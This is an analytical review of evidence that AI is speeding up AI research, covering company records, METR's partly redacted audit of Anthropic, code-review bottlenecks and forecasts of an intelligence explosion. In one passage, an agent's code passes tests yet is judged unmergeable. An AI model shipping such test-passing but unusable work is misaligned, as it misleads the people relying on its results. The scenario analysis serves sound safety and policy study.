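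OpenAI explained in its September post that an AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can change the success rate a lot. For example, if agents succeed at 35 out of 100 tasks, fail at 40, and 25 have unclear outcomes, the success rate is 47% without the unclear tasks and 35% if they count as failures. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the September description may not fit it exactly.

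Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices could have affected the figures. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if researchers give agents harder work as they come to trust them, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid hopeless requests.

Usage has grown even faster than success. The median researcher's daily AI use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, partly because researchers switched to more expensive models. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, though high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of their output. Researchers were also running more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but OpenAI had far more computing power by then, so AI doesn't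 explain the whole increase.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. If the staffing answer is taken literally, a team of six with agents is at least as good as a team of ten without them, so each person with agents is worth about 1.7 people without them. This estimate is well below what the growth in usage might suggest, and it relies on guesses by people who like the product.

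OpenAI has an interest in reporting high numbers, because it sells these agents and had publicly promised an automated research intern by September 2026. But it published the unflattering 25% as well as the 79%, which makes its records more believable than a single headline figure would be. It also wants the law to require other companies to track their progress in public.

### What Anthropic's records show

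Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The true share may be higher, because Anthropic counts only lines it can trace to Claude, and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people. But the share of code is a poor measure of speed, since an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 and approves 80 from Claude produces no more code than before.

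In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. Anthropic says this work would normally take two to three days.

The 76% isn't comparable to OpenAI's numbers, though it looks much better. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, not by how long they take, and has Claude judge whether Claude succeeded without needing corrections.

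Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. After each release, Anthropic gives Claude the code for training a small model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the 52-fold result doesn't imply that real training runs would speed up as much.

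In a more ambitious test, agents tried to work out how a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's full ability. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

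Anthropic's test of research judgement gives some evidence that its models are improving, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated higher only about 20% of the time.

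Claude has also done work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026 it made over 800 fixes for one class of error, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes don't amount to four years of progress, because Anthropic would probably have assigned someone to the work if it had been worth four years of an engineer's time.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to publish impressive figures, since it sells Claude Code and had filed to sell shares to the public by November 2026. Such figures also help it persuade governments to prepare for AI that builds its own successors. But it concedes that its eightfold rise in code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

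### How far do benchmarks overstate?

Naam thinks company records refute the benchmark trends. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. Those in the scenario *AI 2027* are 111 and 114 times as long, by his calculation. He also argues that the gap is growing.

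His larger ratio, 133, uses the best model of September 2026 from any company and implies that OpenAI's agents have an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes. The ratio of 33 is fairer because it compares the company's records with a benchmark estimate for the same models, which removes three-quarters of the gap. But his benchmark horizons are themselves estimates, converted from ECI scores.

Matching the tasks is harder. METR's S-shaped curve for time horizons allows a rough check when applied to OpenAI's success rates for the two task lengths, assuming those lengths are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

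| Horizon in OpenAI's records | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12, so his estimate of the level looks reasonable. His claim about growth is more fragile. The 80% horizon barely moved in seven months, but the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold, which means it doubled about every five months. METR's benchmark horizons double about every four. (A curve through two points is a crude tool, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the range of the data, so only the contrast between the rows deserves much weight.)

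The 80% horizon may not be rising because some failures are unrelated to task length. A researcher might request something impossible, or the computing cluster might break. If one task in ten were bound to fail for such reasons, the 80% horizon in October would be 26 minutes on the remaining tasks, rather than the 16 minutes measured on all tasks. Such problems are rare in METR's tidier tasks.

A time horizon also depends on whose time it measures. METR's benchmark times usually come from skilled people who are new to the code. In its 2025 paper on time horizons, METR reported that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as its own staff to fix issues in METR's code. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long an OpenAI researcher would need, a 12-minute task in its records could be a one- to four-hour task on METR's scale. Together with the doomed tasks, this could explain a gap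 of eightfold to 29-fold. This is the best reply to Naam's figure of 33, though it depends on whose time OpenAI's classifier estimates.

Some of the gap surely reflects a real weakness. In August 2025, METR (2025) gave an AI agent 18 tasks from large open-source projects, with the software already installed and tests ready to run. The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. Most benchmarks would have counted those attempts as successes, but METR judged none of the agent's code good enough to merge as it stood. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own, or was messy.

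If real work lags benchmarks by a constant factor, the effect is only a delay. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. A growing gap would weaken the case for a phase shift more, and whether the gap is growing depends mostly on how much reliability matters. Where answers are easy to check, as with a formal proof, a company can do very well with agents that fail half the time. If a person has to check everything, the checking soon takes up the time that unreliable agents save.

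Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing too little. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws on METR's audit of the company and gives a very different impression, that AI may already have doubled the speed of progress there. Both could be right, since a researcher with a dozen unreliable agents may still get much more done than one with none.

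### More code, but how much more software?

Most software companies don't build AI models, but they have been using coding agents long enough for economists to measure the effects. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares those who took up AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. With successive tools up to the latest autonomous agents, commits (saved changes to code) rose by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by only 30%.

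Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found an even weaker effect inside companies. Their data came from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and covered 718 firms up to March 2026. Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because legal and security approval took longer at some, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with late ones. After a firm adopted coding agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code. They didn't finish significantly more tasks, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 12%. The tasks didn't seem to get bigger either.

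This study was the basis for reports in October 2026 that agents produce more code but no more finished software. A November update, described in Woodruff (2026), *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, weakens that conclusion. It covers 655 firms through August 2026. Lines of code now rise by 44% and finished tasks by 13.7%, which Chen and Stratton call borderline. The new central estimate is higher than the maximum they had allowed in the earlier version. Better agents or more practice with them could explain the change, but so could the different set of firms.

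Even so, less than a third of the extra code turns into extra finished work. Much of the rest is held up in review, where a colleague reads each change before it goes into the product. Changes now take 56% longer to get approved, and reviewers make 39% more comments on each. Firms have moved people from writing to reviewing, but they can't easily hire more reviewers, because 83% of reviews come from someone who already knows the code being changed.

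Other evidence also suggests that code review is a bottleneck. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had a stake in that answer. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites records from 22,000 developers in which review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster than productivity. But Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in reported bugs, so it's unclear whether the extra code is making software worse or only adding to reviewers' work.

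Chen and Stratton also simulated the next five years. If review stays as slow as it is now, software output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding does, output rises by 341%, or about 35% a year. Five-year simulations may be unreliable, but the difference shows how much output depends on review, a single step that people still do.

AI companies might escape this bottleneck more easily than a bank. The code for an experiment often has to work only once, and customers aren't affected if it's badly written. Anthropic also has an automated reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. But it reports that human review has become a bottleneck there too.

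### Paid work and the economy

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on a much wider range of work than programming. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, product videos, games and data analysis. Evaluators compare the AI's result with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

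That is a very fast rise. The odds of success went from about 1 to 39 to about 7 to 10, doubling roughly every two and a half months. A computer can't grade this benchmark, so the result partly answers the complaint that AI improves only where machines can check the answers. However, Anthropic reported the score for its own model, and the projects come with complete instructions and all the necessary files. They exclude work that requires conversations with the client. A customer would also have to identify the 59% of results that weren't good enough, which could take an expert in the case of an architectural drawing.

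Even if AI can do two-fifths of these projects, the effect may not be visible in national productivity statistics, which measure output per hour of work, because large gains in one industry barely move them. Suppose software development makes up 2% of an economy and AI raises its output by 13.7% with the same staff. National output per hour would then see a one-time rise of less than 0.3%, and official figures are far too noisy to reveal that. US productivity grew at an annual rate of about 5% in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of around 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. AI could explain one strong quarter, but so could a swing in demand or companies cutting hours, and statisticians often revise the figures later.

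The employment data are also inconclusive. In the August version of their study, Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of coding agents on the number of people firms employ, and could rule out a fall of more than 2.9%. Weak aggregate statistics are therefore poor evidence against rapid AI progress, though they do show that AI had not transformed the whole economy by late 2025.

### Does slow diffusion explain the gap?

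Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted something like this pattern in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate inventing AI methods from making useful products, deciding to adopt those products and reorganising work around them. Each step has its own speed limit, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor helped little until owners redesigned the building and the flow of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, even if its abilities improve quickly.

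Adoption in software has been much faster than that comparison suggests. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from more than a quarter in late 2024, according to *Vibe Coding*. Within a year of METR's first trial, many developers wouldn't work without AI even if they were paid to. Hospitals and courts will surely take longer to adopt it. Software companies are about the easiest place to introduce AI, since their staff already work on computers and can undo most mistakes.

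The evidence on finished work fits their argument better. Companies adopted the tools quickly and wrote far more code, but couldn't check it fast enough. Most of the 655 firms in the updated study had AI review tools, but people still did the bulk of the reviewing. To get the full benefit, firms would have to revise their rules on who may approve a code change, how much testing it needs and who is responsible if it fails. The rise in the estimate for finished tasks suggests that some of these revisions may be happening within months, though it's too early to be confident.

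Slow diffusion is a much better argument against a sudden economic transformation than against an intelligence explosion. For AI to speed up AI research, only a handful of companies have to reorganise their work. They are the keenest adopters, with early access to the best models and strong reasons to remove whatever slows them down. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck even inside those companies, and OpenAI's records support this view for now, since its agents do very little of the high-level planning.

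## An outside audit of acceleration at Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic choose which of their records to publish, and both have products to sell. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to some of its private records. METR's staff studied them from 12 August to 29 October and published an assessment on 5 November. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI was now the main reason. They also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative.

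### What METR had access to

METR's audit took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The auditors held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also mentions employee surveys. METR's own list of evidence, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), includes metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

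METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities had begun to grow faster and how much of any acceleration was due to AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Scores for unreleased models were especially useful because a company can use a model in its own research before the public sees it. METR also learned when models became available to most Anthropic employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*), so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

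METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the audit, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

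METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. It isn't obvious whether this pressure would raise or lower the main estimate. Rapid progress appeals to people buying shares in Anthropic, and it supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. But it also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

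### How METR got to "twice as fast"

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In dprkay's redrawing of the chart, the scores rise by about 29 points a year in the later period, which implies about 15 points a year in the earlier one.

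The 1.9 is less solid than it looks, because it changes a good deal with the method.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't surprise it |

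The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out. It leaves out the choice of which models to include and the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, for example, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. In one year, Anthropic would have made about 13 months of progress at its old pace under the lowest estimate and nearly three years' worth under the highest.

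METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, and public data aren't enough to tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that 1.9 exaggerates the change. If instead other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, 1.4 is presumably the misleading figure.

METR based its overall judgement on more than AECI, including evidence it couldn't publish. Most but not all of the team agreed that the rate had about doubled.

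### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, AI supplies 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI Anthropic would still be progressing at 1.2 times its old rate. METR says this estimate is substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it.

METR is more confident that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because Anthropic's compute kept growing but no faster than before. Other non-AI factors probably played a large part in late 2025. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

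In the published interviews, one researcher said that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because coding one up took a day or two, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention hiring, by dprkay's count. But Anthropic was also hiring before October 2025, so the old trend already includes the effect of steady recruitment. Hiring explains an acceleration only if it sped up too, or if the new people were unusually good.

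METR believes AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training. But researchers described "signs of life", which METR took to mean that such contributions could come soon.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information without METR's consent. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on them. Anthropic said it made redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version would leave some questions open.

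METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It had seen key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but couldn't describe them publicly.

Readers can compare the scores of Anthropic's released models with Epoch AI's independent scores, and they can draw their own trend lines through METR's chart, as dprkay did. The chart also shows some unreleased models, which outsiders can't test. Readers can't check how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, how METR arrived at 80%, or why it saw no bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. These claims matter most for judging whether a phase shift has begun. METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

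Anthropic doesn't dispute the conclusions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of them matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research. When a committee of the UK House of Commons asked for the full report, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR but wouldn't hand over the redacted material. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the report but doesn't prevent Anthropic from showing it to a committee in confidence.

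This is a strong argument. A confidential review by qualified experts wouldn't help Anthropic's competitors, and it could at least establish whether the hidden evidence supports METR's interpretation.

### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of commitments about what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. In the version that took effect in July 2026, one threshold concerns dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic meets the threshold when both of these hold:

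- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to progress twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the audit and hasn't seen the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

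She may be right, but METR's estimate doesn't quite establish it. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 18 AECI points a year, for example, 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times as fast. But under the policy, Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

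The company had come close to the threshold months earlier. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests were now too easy to measure further improvement. METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

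Reasonable changes of method move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR separately assessed the models that Anthropic had by 15 July. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because a company sets such a threshold so that it can act before the danger is high.

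The disagreement dates back to May, when METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of the Risk Report and found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion. One complaint was that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. According to METR, AI then did speed up research in this way.

### Cotra's inference: from twice the progress to ten times the labour

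If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra estimates how much more in three steps.

Growth in effective compute, measured in doublings, is the sum of growth in training compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency. Training compute didn't start growing faster, so better algorithms must supply all of the extra growth. Suppose each used to contribute half the growth. If total growth doubles while compute's contribution stays the same, algorithms must contribute one and a half times the old total, or three times as much as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. This calculation assumes that AECI rises in line with the number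 of doublings of effective compute.

Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments are equally important, so the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. She also assumes that compute for experiments grew no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. If Anthropic had twice as much experimental compute as its old trend implied, half the labour would be enough.

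Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. When progress speeds up, researchers use up the easier ideas faster and hiring doesn't keep pace, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new rate. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months of this might be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

The last step can make a big difference. Suppose that algorithms used to become three times as efficient every year and that their efficiency now doubles 2.5 times as often. After three months, they are about 1.5 times as efficient as they would have been at the old pace. If new ideas get harder to find as in the growth equation with β = 0.5, the labour uplift has to rise from 6.25 to about 9.4 in those three months, and to about 14 after six, to sustain the faster pace.

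Cotra's result is very sensitive to the number she takes from the audit. The table varies only the overall speed-up. It assumes that algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of growth, and it leaves out the allowance for used-up ideas.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | How much faster algorithms must improve | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
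| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6.3–9 times |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

A 1.4-fold speed-up corresponds to AI that makes researchers about three times as productive, and a twofold speed-up to AI that makes them more than six times as productive. The labour needed also depends heavily on the weight given to compute. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, the labour needed is the cube of the algorithmic speed-up, and doubling overall progress takes 16 to 27 times the labour.

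By tenfold labour, Cotra means that each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside, and does everything faster, including reading and thinking. Having ten times the staff would not be equivalent, because they would duplicate one another's work. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

### Is a tenfold uplift believable?

Anthropic's staff answered informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. In October, their answers averaged a roughly 12-fold speed-up in their own work from the best internal model. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her tenfold estimate. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, which seems right, because developers in its 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. In its May review, METR had also criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its small sample, coarse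 questions and framing.

Other estimates are much lower. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) thought AI had made their work about twice as valuable in March 2026, up from 1.3 times a year earlier, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Their median estimate of the increase in speed was threefold, but METR expects people to gain more speed than value because some of the extra work isn't worth much. When Anthropic suggested in April that Mythos made its staff four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as a claim that Anthropic would be equally happy if it had no AI but each employee did four hours' work in every hour. It considered a gain that large very unlikely.

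Someone who doubts that AI has made researchers ten times as productive can reverse Cotra's argument. If they are only three times as productive, AI has sped up overall progress by about 1.4 times. In that case, either the true acceleration is smaller than METR thinks or something other than AI caused more of it. Kwa's estimate of at least a twofold gain, based on the quantity of merged code, is consistent with both the threefold and tenfold figures.

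The lower figures come from earlier in the year, though, and Anthropic's staff have internal models that most survey respondents don't. A rise from two or three times in the spring to ten times in October would be startling but isn't impossible. Experts had underestimated the trend before. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

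### Earlier automation, or an explosion?

Cotra argues that the acceleration could compound. On a naive extrapolation, she writes, this leads to superintelligence within a year.

The extrapolation combines the claim that AI will soon be able to do all AI research with the claim that progress will keep accelerating after it does. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats these separately. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first, because AI is already speeding up research much more than he expected and is improving faster too. He considers them only moderate evidence for the second, which depends on whether the feedback stays strong enough when the supply of chips is fixed.

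He breaks the feedback loop into three stages.

**A more capable AI supplies more research labour.** Anthropic's benchmark scores rose by about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and if METR is right, this added far more labour than Davidson would have predicted. He now thinks this stage is much stronger than he previously thought.

**More labour produces more research effort.** The evidence here is weaker. If AI labour sped up progress while training compute stayed on trend, labour must help at least somewhat without extra chips. But Davidson already thought the extreme view, that labour barely helps, was unlikely. He is more concerned that compute may limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, and a doubling is little evidence for or against that. He also worries that many good algorithms may emerge only as training runs get larger.

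**More research effort produces more capability.** Some of the faster progress in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI. Davidson takes this as a sign that a given amount of research now achieves a bit more than he had assumed. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied the extra labour should raise that estimate further, unless increased hiring or compute for experiments explains the faster progress.

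Davidson wrote in his first version, on 12 November, that a doubling without a compute bottleneck ruled out strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later he said only that it counted against the most extreme of them. The weaker wording is better, because research can double in speed and still hit a limit at five times its old speed, and because METR's reasons for seeing no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months are among the material Anthropic redacted.

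The cost of using AI may also become a limit. dprkay notes that daily spending on tokens among the OpenAI researchers who use AI most roughly doubled in about five weeks, to $7,500. Even if the company's real cost is a tenth of that, spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unaffordable. Cheaper models would help, but perhaps only for some months.

Even a tenfold uplift doesn't mean that the feedback can sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, that requires research productivity to double with every 4.5 ECI points. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, so it would have to come within about 15 points. Anthropic's models gained about 29 AECI points in the last year. If AECI and ECI points are worth about the same, and the entire tenfold gain arrived within that year, the feedback has been about half as strong as it needs to be. This is an average, and the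 most recent points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. But it supports Davidson's view that the evidence "could still go either way".

He adds that automating AI research would make progress much faster even without an explosion.

### One step, or a new slope?

METR's chart has only a year of one company's models after the break, so a few models strongly influence the new slope. Mowshowitz grants that Anthropic's public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. But he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Adding those scores raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

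They do make a single jump hard to defend, but dprkay's combination of a jump and a smaller change of slope still fits. The slope increases 1.63-fold, or 1.69-fold if the change starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos. The delay makes sense if Mythos caused the acceleration, because researchers need time to learn to use a new model and their improvements then have to go through training. In METR's chart, progress speeds up before Mythos could have had much effect, so either earlier models such as Opus 4.5 were already helping a lot or something other than AI started the acceleration.

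METR's finding about training compute doesn't necessarily exclude a jump, even though a larger training run is the most obvious cause of one. dprkay points out that METR may only have meant that compute didn't start doubling faster, and a single model could still have used more than its predecessors. dprkay guesses that the rate of progress is now about double the old one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, progress has accelerated more than once, as the feedback story predicts, but there are too few models to establish this.

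The break could also be the late gain from reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects. If coding agents had added a second acceleration, the best models in the industry should be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have doubled its pace only once.

METR partly agrees with this. It accepts that factors other than AI played a large role at first, but holds that AI has since become the main cause. The fact that Anthropic has kept up its faster pace can't decide between the two views, because OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. A further acceleration at Anthropic, well after any gain from reinforcement learning had ended, would be much harder for nostalgebraist to explain. OpenAI's faster improvement in pretraining during 2026 is some evidence that Anthropic isn't a special case, though OpenAI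 may have been catching up on work it had neglected.

It is also unclear what sort of progress has doubled. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest scores depend on fewer informative questions. dprkay suspects that indices such as AECI may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can already do.

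Choosing what to research is a messier task, and METR's estimate is little evidence of whether AI is getting better at it twice as fast. This may not matter much in the near future, because much of AI research is well-specified work such as writing code, running experiments and fixing failed training runs. It matters more for the jump from making a company's researchers much faster to not needing them.

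## What experts, forecasters and AI companies predict

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. Three years of fast progress explain part of that gap. But forecasts made within a few months of one another in 2026 also differ by decades, partly because the forecasters were answering different questions.

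### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts runs the best-known survey of the field. In 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published AI research. They gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, assuming science continues undisrupted. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date was 2060.

AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation. The 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for every task, which makes little sense because an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may have pictured a world where people still want human priests, or may not have thought carefully about the question. The first explanation is weak, because the question was whether machines could do the work, not whether people would let them.

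The answers about AI research are just as odd. Respondents gave a 25% chance of machines doing every task by about 2032, but only a 5% chance of AI doing an AI researcher's job by 2033. AI research is one of the tasks, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Perhaps "every task" makes people think about technology in general, while the name of a job makes them think about all its awkward parts. Whatever the reason, changing a few words can move the answer by much more than the 13 years it moved between 2022 and 2023.

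*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts found that most groups responded to its survey at similar rates, so enthusiasts probably weren't much more likely to answer than other researchers. But people who choose to work on AI may be more optimistic about it to begin with. Researchers who publish papers also aren't necessarily good at forecasting.

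The biggest problem with the 2047 date is its age. It comes from a 2023 survey whose respondents had never seen a reasoning model or a useful coding agent. By January 2026, AI Impacts had published a reanalysis of the answers and a guide to its methods, but no newer survey. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is more recent but much smaller. It draws on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Those at frontier companies disagreed with those at universities about timelines.

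### Panels and forecasting communities

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys its members every month to keep its forecasts current. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at frontier companies and policy specialists. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and members of the public.

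Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

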